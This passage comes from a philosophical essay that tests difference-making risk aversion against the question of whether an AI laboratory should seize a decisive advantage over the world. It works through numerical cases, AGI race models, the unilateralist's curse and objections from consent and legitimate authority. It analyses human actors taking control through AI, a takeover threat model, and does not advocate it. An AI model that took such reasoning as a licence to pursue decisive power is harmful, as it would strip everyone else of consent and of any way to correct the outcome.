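The score changes sign when t is about 7.4 per cent, which is within the advocate's own range. Expected value favours seizing until t reaches 25 per cent, and overall-value risk aversion favours it until t reaches about 21 per cent. A small disagreement about a ruler's character could therefore reverse the choice of an actor that is risk averse about the difference it makes, without changing the choice under either of the other two approaches.

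### The missing numbers

To apply the difference-making rule, an actor would need a default, a scale of value that covers dictatorship and extinction as well as flourishing, a probability for each kind of future under each option, and a degree of risk aversion. People have offered guesses about some of these. The actor would also need the correlation between the future if it seizes the advantage and the future if it abstains, which none of the companies, governments or critics discussed here has supplied. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of catastrophe under each option would not determine that correlation.

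As noted earlier, the correlation depends on which dangers the two futures share. That depends in turn on what abstaining would lead to.

| Danger if the actor seizes | Would it also threaten the default future? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can control the AI system | Yes, if a rival would build a similar one; much less if abstaining ends the race |
| Rivals attack to stop the project | Only if another project would provoke a similar attack |
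| The people in control rule badly | Partly, since a different group would be in control |

The actor therefore can't estimate the correlation until it has settled on a default.

A danger common to both futures can affect the choice in an unexpected way. Suppose that, if AI can be controlled at all, seizing has an 80 per cent chance of turning a bad future into a good one and a 10 per cent chance of doing the reverse. If control is certain to be possible, seizing scores −100 + 100 × 0.9² + 100 × 0.8² = 45. Now suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that nobody can control AI, in which case the future is worth 0 whoever builds it. The chance of doing good falls to 20 per cent and the chance of doing harm to 2.5 per cent, so the score is

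−100 + 100 × 0.975² + 100 × 0.2² = −0.94.

The actor now abstains, although seizing would still improve the world by 17.5 on average. An actor following either of the other rules would seize in both cases. The chances of good and harm have fallen by the same proportion, but squaring reduces the weight on a small chance of good much more than the weight on a small chance of harm. A higher correlation made the actor more willing to seize in the earlier table, where each future kept its even chance of being good, but here the shared danger makes both futures worse.

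Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from its models and whether their benefits justify it. An actor maximising expected value needs roughly this comparison. To apply the difference-making rule, the company would also have to estimate how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened if it had stopped.

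## What happens when several actors reason this way?

When an actor works out the difference it makes, it treats everyone else's choices as part of the background. If several actors do this, their separate choices can lead to an outcome certain to be worse than another they could have produced together. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with two agents, Rio and Renzo.

### Rio and Renzo

Each of the two actors can do nothing or choose one of two projects, Safe or Risky. Safe saves two lives for certain but does harm equivalent to the loss of x lives, where x is small and positive. Risky has an even chance of saving four lives or none. If both choose Risky, one saves four lives and the other saves none. The table shows the total good done, in lives.

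| | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo chooses Safe | 4 − 2x | 2 − x or 6 − x |
| Renzo chooses Risky | 2 − x or 6 − x | 4 |

(The working paper misprints the entry for two Safe choices as "44 − 2x".)

Whatever Renzo does, Rio makes a difference of 2 − x with Safe and of 0 or 4 with Risky. With r(p) = p², Safe scores 2 − x and Risky scores 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so Rio prefers Safe while x is below 1. The square-root utility function gives the same threshold. Renzo reasons the same way, so both choose Safe and together do 4 − 2x units of good, although both choosing Risky would have guaranteed 4. At x = 0.9, they lose 1.8 of those 4 units.

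Learning Renzo's plans would not change Rio's mind, because the good that Renzo does drops out of Rio's calculation, as the neighbour's gift does in Mustafa's case.

This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each pursue their own aims and end up with a result that both like less than another they could have reached. If Rio and Renzo both chose Risky, one of them would have saved nobody and would wish that both had chosen Safe. Greaves and colleagues therefore call this a collective defeat of goodness rather than collective self-defeat.

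### Strong collective defeat

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody would prefer to change their own choice, given what the others are doing. Greaves and colleagues say that a group's preferences exhibit strong collective defeat of goodness if, in some situation where the members assign the same probabilities to the states of nature, every Nash equilibrium is statewise dominated by another combination of choices open to them. Rio and Renzo's preferences meet this definition. Each prefers Safe whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose Safe, but the outcome would be better in every state of nature if both chose Risky.

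Expected-utility maximisers with shared values and beliefs cannot suffer this kind of defeat. They have the same utility function and probabilities, so they all assign the same expected utility to each combination of choices. If everyone else plays their part in the combination with the highest expected utility, nobody can do better by departing from it, so it is an equilibrium. No other combination statewise dominates it, since a dominating combination would have a higher expected utility.

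The proof requires only a shared ranking that respects statewise dominance, so it also covers actors who are equally risk averse about overall value. Suppose Rio and Renzo are two such actors. If Renzo chooses Risky, the world's score is 4 if Rio also chooses Risky and 3 − x if Rio chooses Safe, so both choosing Risky is an equilibrium. Both choosing Safe is also an equilibrium while x is below 1, and the pair might get stuck there, but talking to each other would solve this. Actors who are risk averse about their own differences have no shared ranking, because Rio ranks combinations by Rio's difference and Renzo ranks them by Renzo's.

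People who care only about the goodness of the world can still get poor results. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with lunch plans. Two friends who cannot communicate may go to different restaurants because each is wrong about where the other is going. Another pair may meet for pizza when both would have preferred curry, because each correctly expects the other to go for pizza. A third pair may disagree about the likely consequences of dining apart. The problems in these cases are, respectively, a false belief, a failure to coordinate and a disagreement about the facts. Rio and Renzo have true beliefs about each other, agree on the probabilities and have no better equilibrium to coordinate on, so we are left to blame their preferences, which give too much weight to their own place in the world.

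Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that one could suspect them of designing the definition to excuse ordinary benevolence. One of their examples is harder to dismiss. In it, Hong is risk averse about overall value and Liu goes by expected value. The table gives the value of the world on heads and on tails, with numbers chosen to fit the example.

| | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong chooses A | 50 or 150 | 10 or 210 |
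| Hong chooses B | 80 for certain | 40 or 140 |

With r(p) = p², Hong prefers B whatever Liu does, by 80 to 75 or by 65 to 60. Liu also prefers B either way, by 110 to 100 or by 90 to 80. They end up with 40 or 140, depending on the coin, which in each case is 10 less than if both had chosen A. Greaves and colleagues allow that either benevolence requires one particular degree of risk aversion, or the definition should exclude groups whose members differ in their risk aversion. Laboratories and governments surely differ in how cautious they are, so judging by overall value would not fully protect them. But Hong and Liu lose out because their attitudes differ, whereas Rio and Renzo lose out even though their attitudes are identical.

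Aversion to unknown probabilities can cause the same trouble. In another of the paper's cases, two people each choose between two urns to bet on, one betting on black and the other on red. A win saves 10 lives with the first urn, which holds equal numbers of each colour, and slightly more with the second, whose proportions are unknown. Someone who dislikes not knowing their own odds of success picks the first urn. If both do so, exactly one wins and they save 10 lives. If both had picked the second urn, exactly one would still have won, and they would have saved more.

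### Two laboratories with rival safety methods

Suppose two AI laboratories can each develop a different safety method. Exactly one method will work, making the world 40 better, but nobody knows which. Each laboratory could instead do routine testing, which makes the world 12 better for certain. Each laboratory squares the probability of success, so it scores developing a method at 40 × (1/2)² = 10 and chooses testing. Together they make the world 24 better, but developing both methods would have made it 40 better for certain.

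An enforceable contract would get both laboratories to develop their methods. Suppose the contract binds neither laboratory until both sign, and that each would otherwise do testing. If one laboratory did nothing, the world would gain 12 from the other's testing. If it signs, the world gains 40. Signing therefore makes a certain difference of 28, compared with 12 from testing, so both sign. A promise alone would not hold, because each would rather go back to testing once the other is committed.

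The loss is certain only because exactly one method works. If the two methods succeeded or failed independently, both would fail a quarter of the time. But with more laboratories, the loss becomes nearly certain even under independence. If 100 laboratories faced this choice, testing would add 1,200 in total. Developing the methods would add 2,000 on average, and would add 1,200 or less only about once in 25,000 times. This would not hold if the methods shared a hidden flaw, because they could then all fail together however many laboratories there were.

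### When only some actors are cautious

Restraint has a further cost if only some actors practise it. Suppose a careful laboratory and a reckless one are both within reach of a decisive advantage, and the future is worth either 100 or 0. The chance that it is worth 100 is 50 per cent if the careful laboratory seizes the advantage and 30 per cent if it abstains and leaves control to the reckless one. If the two futures are independent, seizing has a 15 per cent chance of ruining a good future and a 35 per cent chance of rescuing a bad one, and scores

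−100 + 100 × 0.85² + 100 × 0.35² = −15.5.

The careful laboratory seizes the advantage only if its chance of producing a good future is above 64 per cent, more than double its rival's. If it abstains, any other laboratory that is equally careful and no more competent would abstain too, which leaves the reckless laboratory in control.

Safety standards can fall in a similar way. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) begins with the Manhattan Project physicists, some of whom feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought accepting Nazi rule was better than running any such risk. He later decided to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million.

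In Polborn's model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions give a player a better chance of beating its rivals, but the chance of a catastrophe that hits everyone depends on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player that is stricter than its loosest rival can therefore relax to the same level without adding danger. All the players end up equally lax, and the level they can sustain depends only on the player that most wants to win. If a small technical edge is likely enough to decide the contest, they all drop their restrictions almost entirely, even if they value victory very little compared with survival.

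*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety lowers the chance of doom. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but they still race when it is above that size and the expected payoff is negative. Dziuda explains why in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

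As an invented example, suppose two firms are racing to build AGI. Whichever builds it has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each firm loses 100, and otherwise the winner gains 60. Building AGI first is therefore worth −20 on average. A firm that stays out while its rival builds AGI can expect −50. If it enters and has an even chance of being first, it can expect −35, so it enters. If neither firm built AGI, both would get 0.

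The two models disagree about how the number of competitors affects risk. Polborn finds that a race between two players can be the most dangerous, because with more players, loosening safety slightly is less likely to decide who wins. In the 2026 model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed and raises the risk. A government that wanted to make a race safer by merging competitors would need to know which model was closer to the truth.

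Risk aversion about its own difference would keep a firm out of such a race only if the firm believed its entry added to the danger, though even a small addition can be enough. If the disaster would strike in the same states of nature whoever built AGI, it cancels out when the firm subtracts the default outcome. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same cancellation in a model of countries racing for AGI, where the shared harm from catastrophe does not affect the point at which a country is indifferent between its options. In the invented example, entering then makes a difference of +60 with probability one quarter and otherwise none, which scores 3.75, so the firm enters. If its entry raised the chance of disaster from 50 to 52 per cent, the score would be about −0.5 and the firm would stay out. A firm going by its average payoff would still enter even if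 doing so raised the chance to 61 per cent.

Restraint may also change what rivals do. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each decide when to stop development for good. The risk depends only on the more advanced technology, so it continues if just one firm stops. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, who replied "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

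If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, the race in this model always ends at a limited level of technology. If each learns this slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes, because stopping first does little to make the other stop. In a simplified version of the model, disaster is certain if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, even when both would be willing to stop. A careful laboratory therefore does more good by abstaining if its rivals can verify that it has abstained, and its estimate of the default should account for their response.

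### When the most optimistic actor decides

Suppose several well-meaning actors can each carry out a plan alone, and each does so if its own estimate of the plan's value is positive. The plan then goes ahead whenever the most optimistic estimate is positive, even if most of the actors think it harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If the true value is −1 and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor wrongly goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. If the actors' errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four actors and 82 per cent with ten.

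One of their possible examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction. He first decided to tell nobody, and others may have done the same. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this started the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

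An actor can correct for the curse by asking how good the plan is likely to be if everyone else has considered it and declined. Suppose the true values of such plans also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two actors then get the best results if each goes ahead only when its estimate is above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. If three laboratories could seize a decisive advantage and have declined, a fourth that wants to do so should suspect that it is mistaken.

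This argument supports restraint even without difference-making risk aversion. The other actors' refusals are evidence that lowers the expected value of seizing the advantage, so an actor that maximizes expected value should take them into account. Such an actor will never choose an option that is stochastically dominated according to its revised probabilities. But the argument gives no reason for restraint to an actor without peers, whereas the difference-making rule might. It also assumes that the plan has the same value whoever carries it out. A laboratory may say that a decisive advantage would be dangerous if others held it but safe if it did. The others' decisions not to seize power for themselves would then be weak evidence against the laboratory's plan, and whether they trusted this laboratory with the advantage would be more relevant.

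The unilateralist's curse can also undermine restraint. When a plan needs everyone's cooperation, the most pessimistic actor can block it, just as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. A joint AI project that required every leading state to join would have the same problem. If only one state refused to join, it should ask whether it was being too pessimistic.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors become less willing to act or refuse alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They could do this by sharing information, correcting their own estimates or accepting a majority vote. But if only actors able to carry out the plan could vote, the vote would exclude those that had never developed the ability because they thought the plan wrong, such as AI laboratories that had dropped out of the race on principle. It would also exclude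 billions of other people who would have to live with the result. And the principle works only if everyone follows it, because a laboratory that ignored the vote could still take control.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors themselves doubt whether conformity would have improved history. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. They answer that unilateral successes may be more memorable than failures, and that strong deference to authority may have made people in earlier societies too reluctant to act alone. The historical record is a poor guide to seizing a decisive advantage, because everyone else was still free to respond to Ellsberg's leak, whereas someone who dominated the world could prevent others from correcting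 the mistake.

### Caution about the group's difference

Rio and Renzo could also avoid their loss by being risk averse about the difference they make together. If both choose Risky, they save four lives for certain, which is more than 4 − 2x. Greaves and colleagues note that strong collective defeat cannot happen within a group whose members are all risk averse about the difference they make together. The members would again share one ranking, though they might still need the phone call to settle on the better equilibrium.

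But Greaves and colleagues wonder why the group should contain just Rio and Renzo, when it could contain everyone. If groups are smaller, the same problem can arise between them. Suppose two countries each treat their own laboratories as a group. Each country can back a national safety programme that adds 80 if it works, or pay for testing that adds 24 for certain, and exactly one of the two programmes will work. A programme scores 20 and testing scores 24, so both countries choose testing. The world gains 48, when backing both programmes would have added 80 for certain.

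Whether to seize the advantage also depends on which actors count as one group. Suppose the leader and its rival form a group whose default is that neither builds superintelligence, which leaves the world worth 50 for certain. If the rival wins, the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, and if the leader seizes the advantage, 100 + x or 0. Measured from 50, a win for the rival scores −25 and seizing scores −25 + x/4. The group therefore prefers that neither side builds unless x exceeds 100. However, the leader cannot bring that about alone, and if the rival refuses to stop, seizing scores higher for the group for any positive x. When the leader considered only its own difference and the two futures were independent, it abstained until x reached 150.

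Because the value of the group's default is certain here, the group ranks the options as an actor that is risk averse about overall value would. As the group grows, fewer people's choices remain in the background. Greaves and colleagues suspect that this reasoning leads from difference-making back to ordinary benevolence. Anyone who wants to avoid that conclusion needs a principled reason to stop expanding the group at a laboratory, an industry, a country or an alliance.

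## Does the dominance result show that the rule is wrong?

The dominance result shows that difference-making risk aversion is not a form of pure benevolence, which is a narrower claim than that it is wrong. Greaves and colleagues argue that a purely benevolent person prefers whichever option is better, and so always prefers an option that stochastically dominates another in the goodness of the world. Someone who is risk averse about the difference they make sometimes prefers the dominated option, as in the coin case, so their preferences are not purely benevolent. Greaves and colleagues also argue for this conclusion from collective defeat, though they do not claim that this second argument is entirely watertight.

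The paper explicitly stops short of calling the preferences morally inappropriate. It does not assume that only consequences matter, so some consideration other than benevolence might justify the rule. Greaves is also cautious in her talk, where she calls this way of thinking "perhaps morally suspect" or at any rate not purely benevolent. But the paper adds that benevolence is often the most important moral consideration, and that departing from it is wrong in those cases. It also notes that many people with these preferences believe they are being benevolent.

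A laboratory that says it works for the benefit of humanity is one of those believers. The argument also applies to a government that thinks it owes more to its own citizens than to everyone else, because Greaves and colleagues allow benevolence to give extra weight to some people. Such a government could measure the value of an outcome by how well its citizens do, and the rule could still lead it to choose an option that is stochastically dominated on that measure.

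In the independent case with x = 140, abstaining gives an even chance of a future worth 100 or 0, and seizing gives an even chance of one worth 240 or 0, but the rule requires abstaining. A defender of the rule must either reject stochastic dominance as a requirement or find a reason for abstaining other than benevolence, and that reason has to be good enough for an actor deciding for everyone.

### The wish for a meaningful life

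Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people with these preferences really want their own lives to be more meaningful. Someone whose donations save hundreds of children has done something significant, while someone who gives the same money to prevent extinction will almost certainly change nothing and may feel that the sacrifice was pointless. A person who wants a meaningful life and dislikes risk would naturally dislike risk in the difference they make.

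The paper answers that it is doubtful whether this motive is coherent for anyone who hoped to find meaning in being benevolent. Once they learn that the preference works against benevolence, they can't regard acting on it as a way of living benevolently. The paper calls the result a "semi-egoistic halfway house". This answer does not apply to someone who finds meaning elsewhere, for instance in never having made anything worse.

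In any case, the wish for meaning may not favour abstaining. A donor who plays safe by funding bednets probably still makes a difference, whereas an actor that abstains makes none if abstaining is the default. Someone who dreads a life that changed nothing should find that unattractive, and might be drawn to seizing power as the most significant act available. The wish for meaning supports restraint only if we also assume that ruining a good future would spoil a life more than rescuing a bad future would improve it.

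It is also unclear whose life is supposed to gain the meaning. Laboratories and states don't have lives, though the people who run them do. In *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel observes that crimes committed in public roles don't seem fully attributable to the individuals who commit them, apart from a few figures such as Hitler and Stalin. If a role reduces someone's responsibility for an act, it presumably reduces the act's personal significance too. Someone who came to dominate the world might well be another exception. But that person would be like a trustee who turns down a much better investment for her clients because she wants to retire without a loss on her record. In the test case, the clients are everyone, and the investment would have improved their future by 70 on average.

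Concern for meaning is more defensible when it is about humanity as a whole. If one actor decided the future for everybody, other people's efforts would matter less, even if the actor decided well. But this loss is a reason to assign the seized future a lower value, which all three rules can take into account. If the loss lowered the value of a good seized future by more than 140, expected value and overall-value risk aversion would favour abstaining too.

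### Do actors know their own effects better?

Another defence accepts that what matters is how good the world is, but recommends the rule as a practical method. A donor can make an educated guess about how much good bednets will add, but has no idea how much value the whole world will contain. Parents may likewise do the most good by looking after their own children, whose needs they know best. On this view, people with limited knowledge should take actions that will probably add value and avoid those that might subtract it.

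This is reasonable for Mustafa, whose gift adds to whatever value the world already has. But an actor that seizes a decisive advantage replaces one future with another, so it has to know about both futures to estimate the difference it makes.

The actor may even know less about the difference than about the future it would create. Suppose the values of the two futures are equally uncertain, each with standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The variance of the difference is then

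2σ²(1 − ρ),

which is smaller than σ², the variance of the seized future's value, only if ρ is above one half. With x = 0, each future has a standard deviation of 50. If they are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of about 71. The actor would know its difference better than its total only if the chance that both futures would be good were above 37.5 per cent. So the defence fails where the two futures are only weakly related, which is also where the rule objects most strongly to seizing.

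By their own standard, someone who adopts the rule as a means to a better world must also avoid dominated options, and ignorance about the rest of the world can make that harder. *Exceeding Expectations* describes Bob, who can have 100 units of value for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500. His uncertainty about everything else follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails, and there is an even chance that the background value is more than 10,000 from the centre. The gamble then stochastically dominates the certain 100. With r(p) = p², the certain option scores 100 and the gamble 15, so Bob would choose the dominated option if he followed the rule. The result applies to Bob even though he holds a commonsense, non-utilitarian view on which there are many kinds of reasons for action.

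A defender could restrict the rule to cases where it doesn't recommend a dominated option. But an actor needs probabilities for the total value of the world under each option to identify those cases, and the defence starts from the premise that people don't have those probabilities.

### Being the one who caused it

Many people think it matters morally who brings about an outcome. Someone who takes no credit for value that would have existed anyway may therefore prefer A to B in the coin case.

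People also distinguish between making an outcome more likely and causing it. Suppose two people drive home equally drunk. One arrives safely, and the other kills a child who runs into the road. We blame the second driver more, though they took the same risk. Philosophers call this moral luck. It seems to show that part of the moral worth of an action depends on what it causes. If so, it makes sense to avoid actions that could easily be harmful or futile.

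But moral luck concerns how we judge people afterwards. Before they set off, neither driver had more reason than the other to leave the car at home. A laboratory deciding whether to seize power also has to choose before it knows the outcome.

An actor that cared about what it caused would also use a different calculation from the rule's. In the test case, an actor that seizes power causes a ruined future half the time. An actor that cared about what it caused would count all of those cases as harm. Under the rule, only half of them count, because in the others the default future would have been ruined too.

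Its verdict would then depend on how bad it is to cause a ruined future. If the actor counts only the value of the future it causes, abstaining scores 0 and seizing scores 240 × (1/2)² = 60, so the actor seizes. If the actor also counts a ruined future as 100 units of harm, seizing scores −100 + 340 × (1/2)² = −15, so the actor abstains. Neither calculation uses the value of the default future, so neither would change if the two futures were more closely correlated.

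Placing value on being the cause can also lead someone to act badly, as it did when Jacinta jumped into the pond ahead of a better rescuer. An actor could avoid her mistake by caring only that *someone* causes the good. But it would then no longer have any reason to treat its own contribution as special, because a rival that built a good future would meet that condition too.

A more promising argument appeals to how we judge other people. Suppose that Jane, a major philanthropist, moves millions from programmes against child malnutrition to improving conditions on insect farms. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the insects are sentient, and that there are enough of them to make up for the low probability. Many people would protest that she has almost certainly wasted the money. They aren't worried about the meaning of Jane's life or their own record, so their attitude isn't self-regarding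 in the way that Greaves and colleagues describe.

The protest shows that difference-making risk aversion needn't be vanity, but it doesn't remove the dominance problem. An onlooker who wants Jane to choose A over B in the coin case still wants the option with worse chances for the world. The onlooker's attitude is also unhelpful in a race. Suppose that either the leader or its rival will end up in control, with equal and independent chances of governing well. An onlooker who judges each by the difference it makes would disapprove equally of either taking over from the other.

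Onlookers would surely object to a laboratory that seized the world in the test case. But since they would be living in that world, they would probably object to not having been asked rather than to the spread in the laboratory's contribution.

A last defence of this kind holds that improvement itself is valuable. Many people think a life that starts badly and gets steadily better is preferable to one with the same total happiness that gets worse. If the same is true of the world, a benevolent actor should care whether things improve. Improvement here means a change from an earlier time to a later one, so the baseline is the present, whose value is the same in every state of nature. As noted earlier, the rule respects stochastic dominance when the baseline is certain, so in the test case the actor would seize the advantage.

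### Only statewise dominance makes anyone worse off

The replies so far accept stochastic dominance as a test of benevolence, but a bolder reply rejects it. A lone actor following the rule respects statewise dominance. It violates stochastic dominance only because it isn't indifferent between options that offer the same chances of the same outcomes, such as A and C in the coin case. According to this reply, insisting that the actor should be indifferent assumes what Greaves and colleagues need to prove. Only a statewise dominated option is certain never to turn out better than the alternative. In the test case, abstaining has a one-quarter chance of leaving the world 100 better off than seizing would have.

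The reply is consistent, and Greaves and colleagues have no proof that someone must give it up. But they have a good argument that a benevolent person wouldn't make it, and the argument is especially strong when one actor decides for everyone. Suppose a good future is equally good for each person. If the actor abstains, each person has an even chance of a life worth 100 or nothing. If it seizes the advantage, each has an even chance of a life worth 240 or nothing. Judging by their own prospects, everyone should want the actor to seize it. If the actor abstains because of how the outcomes pair up across states of nature, its reason isn't about any person's prospects.

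The defender could answer that harm and rescue aren't morally equal, so a person whose good future the actor destroyed has a stronger complaint than a person it failed to save. Many people would agree. But with x = 0 and independent futures, the rule gives a one-quarter chance of ruining a good future seven times as much weight as a one-quarter chance of rescuing a bad one. If both chances fall to 5 per cent, the ratio rises to 39, because the rule squares the probabilities. An actor who simply thought harming was worse than failing to help would have no reason to increase the ratio so much as both chances shrank.

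Another reason to give up stochastic dominance is that, with enough background uncertainty, respecting it can require people to accept long shots like Bob's. Some find that fanatical and may prefer to keep only statewise dominance. This reason doesn't apply here, because the test case involves only even chances.

An actor that faced the test case many times, with independent results, and always abstained would almost certainly end up with a worse total. Seizing control of the world happens at most once, so the statewise reply is safer here than it would be for a donor who gives every month. But the reply depends on there being only one actor. When several actors follow the rule, the result can be worse in every state of nature, as it was for Rio and Renzo, and anyone who says that only statewise dominance matters has to count that as a failure.

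### Consent, authority and risk

The most familiar objections to seizing power have little to do with how much good would result. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a lifting drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, but Häggström, writing shortly before the release of GPT-5, complained that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked very few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

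It is unclear exactly what asking would involve. Informed consent in medicine gives each patient a veto, and giving one to every person on Earth would prohibit any project that affected many people. Anything less leaves some people exposed to risks they refused. Häggström concludes that the medical model fits poorly, but that AI companies still need collective democratic consent. That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He adds that success would also transform everyone's life, so consent is needed even if no catastrophe follows.

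*Principles for the AGI race* is mainly about authority. Saunders, who wrote it after three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, thinks that anyone making a decision that risks disaster should seek as broad and legitimate an authority as the circumstances allow. At a minimum, the decision should involve people without a conflict of interest, and ideally people from other countries. He also warns against giving power to unaccountable people or institutions. In 1945 the physicist Leo Szilárd and others petitioned President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the atomic bomb, but the petition never reached him. By then the scientists who had urged the government to consider a bomb had no say in how it was used.

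These objections respond to different facts from the rule. The table starts from the test case and changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the test case | The rule's objection | Lack of consent | Lack of accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two futures always succeed or fail together | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Seizing is certain to improve the future | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
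| An informed world public votes for seizing | Remains | Disappears | Remains |

A higher correlation weakens the rule's case against seizing the advantage, but the actor would still have failed to ask just as many people and would be no easier to remove from power. Political philosophers who define freedom as not being at the mercy of someone else's will would object to a decisive advantage even if the ruler who held it were certain to be kind.

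The third row raises a different problem for the rule. If people had understood the odds and voted for the seizure, an actor that refused because it might make a negative difference would be overriding their choice in order to protect its own record. The worry that voters could never take the power back would be a better reason to refuse.

### The duty not to impose risk

Of the reasons outside benevolence, a duty not to impose risks comes closest to supporting the rule. A review on the law site Jotwell describes the legal philosopher John Oberdiek's theory that risking harm to others is wrong on the face of it, even if the harm never happens. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) discusses the popular explanation that the risk is itself a harm. Such a duty needs limits, because almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* says that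 an ethics based on rights has to work out which risks people's rights rule out, and that attempts to do so had produced only philosophical sketches.

Whether the duty behaves like the rule depends on what counts as imposing a risk. If imposing a risk means exposing people to a possible disaster of one's own making, an actor that seizes in the test case imposes a 50 per cent risk, however the two futures are correlated. If it means making disaster more likely, the actor imposes no risk, because abstaining also carries a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The objection weakens with correlation only on a third reading, where the risk is of destroying a future that would have been good. That risk falls from 25 per cent to zero as the two futures go from independent to always succeeding or failing together.

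The third reading gives the rule's defender a reason to compare outcomes state by state, which none of the earlier replies did convincingly. But it supports a limit on the chance of doing harm, not the kind of score the rule uses. An actor that refused to accept more than a 10 per cent chance of destroying a good future would abstain in the test case even if the prize were a million times larger, whereas the rule would let it seize the advantage once x passed 150.

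Saunders proposes something between a limit and a score. He thinks that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, he suggests, but ten times might be. For a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, the difference-making rule also implies a minimum ratio. At its threshold, where the chance of success is p, the average benefit divided by the average cost comes to

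1 + 1/p.

With equal gains and losses, p is 71 per cent and the ratio is about 2.4. The ratio reaches 10 only when the gain is 80 times the loss, so Saunders's margin is the stricter of the two when the gain is any smaller relative to the loss.

He wants a margin because the people doing the calculation may be wrong, and he wants independent reviewers to check it for bias. If the actor in the test case believed it had a 50 per cent chance of producing a good future, but the true chance were 20 per cent, the seized future would be worth 48 on average, compared with 50 for the default. Seizing would then be a mistake by the ordinary average and would no longer dominate abstaining. Better evidence could justify a smaller margin for error, but the rule penalises spread even when the actor knows the probabilities exactly. If the actor kept a tenfold margin regardless of the evidence, and counted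 gains and losses state by state, it would abstain in the independent case until x reached 450, and so would also reject options that stochastically dominate abstaining.

The need for consent and legitimate authority therefore explains why seizing would be wrong in many cases, even without difference-making risk aversion. These constraints on what an actor may do to others are agent-relative, meaning that each actor must avoid committing the wrong itself, even if someone else will otherwise commit it. Greaves and colleagues point out that non-consequentialist theories ordinarily include agent-relative constraints, separate from their account of promoting the good. An actor who abstains for this reason doesn't have to claim that abstaining is the benevolent choice.

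A rival might take control if the leader abstains, and nobody will have consented to the rival's rule either. If the lack of consent is just one more bad feature of an outcome, it is present on both sides and may cancel out. But if it is a constraint, the leader still must not seize control, even though abstaining may have terrible consequences. Saunders allows for some pressure from rivals, since he asks only for as much authority as circumstances permit, but he wants anyone who cites a rival to have first checked how close the rival is and tried negotiating.

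## Can the rule be changed so that it never picks a dominated option?

Someone who likes the caution of difference-making risk aversion but not its dominated choices could try to amend the rule. St Jules, a consequentialist with some sympathy for difference-making risk aversion, proposes several amendments in *Better difference-making views* (2024). A good test for them is the case where the default future and the seized future succeed or fail independently. In that case, seizing dominates abstaining for every x above 0, but under the original rule the actor abstains until x reaches 150.

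### Removing dominated options first

The actor could remove every stochastically dominated option and apply the rule to the rest. In the test case this eliminates abstaining, so the actor seizes for every x above 0.

By construction, this change stops the rule from picking a dominated option, but it doesn't change the actor's reasoning in other cases. Suppose the chance that the seized future is good is 49.9 per cent instead of 50. Abstaining now has a slightly better chance of a good future than seizing, so seizing no longer dominates it and the actor strikes out nothing. The value of x needed for seizing jumps from 0 to 151. Someone who cared about the chances of good outcomes wouldn't change their mind so sharply over a tenth of a percentage point.

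Under the amendment, an option that the actor doesn't choose can also change its choice between two others. In the coin case, doing nothing leaves the world worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. A makes it worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails, and B, with x = 1, makes it worth 10 on heads and 21 on tails. A further option, E, makes it worth 15 for certain. The scores are 10 for A, 7.5 for E and 5.25 for B. If only A and E are available, the actor chooses A. If B is available too, it dominates A, so the actor rules out A and then chooses E over B.

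### Sorting the outcomes

The original rule picks dominated options because its score depends on which outcome occurs in which state of nature. An actor could remove this dependence by sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best before subtracting. In the test case, the sorted outcomes are 0 and 100 for the default and 0 and 100 + x for seizing, each with probability one half. The difference is 0 or x, which scores x/4, so the actor seizes for every x above 0.

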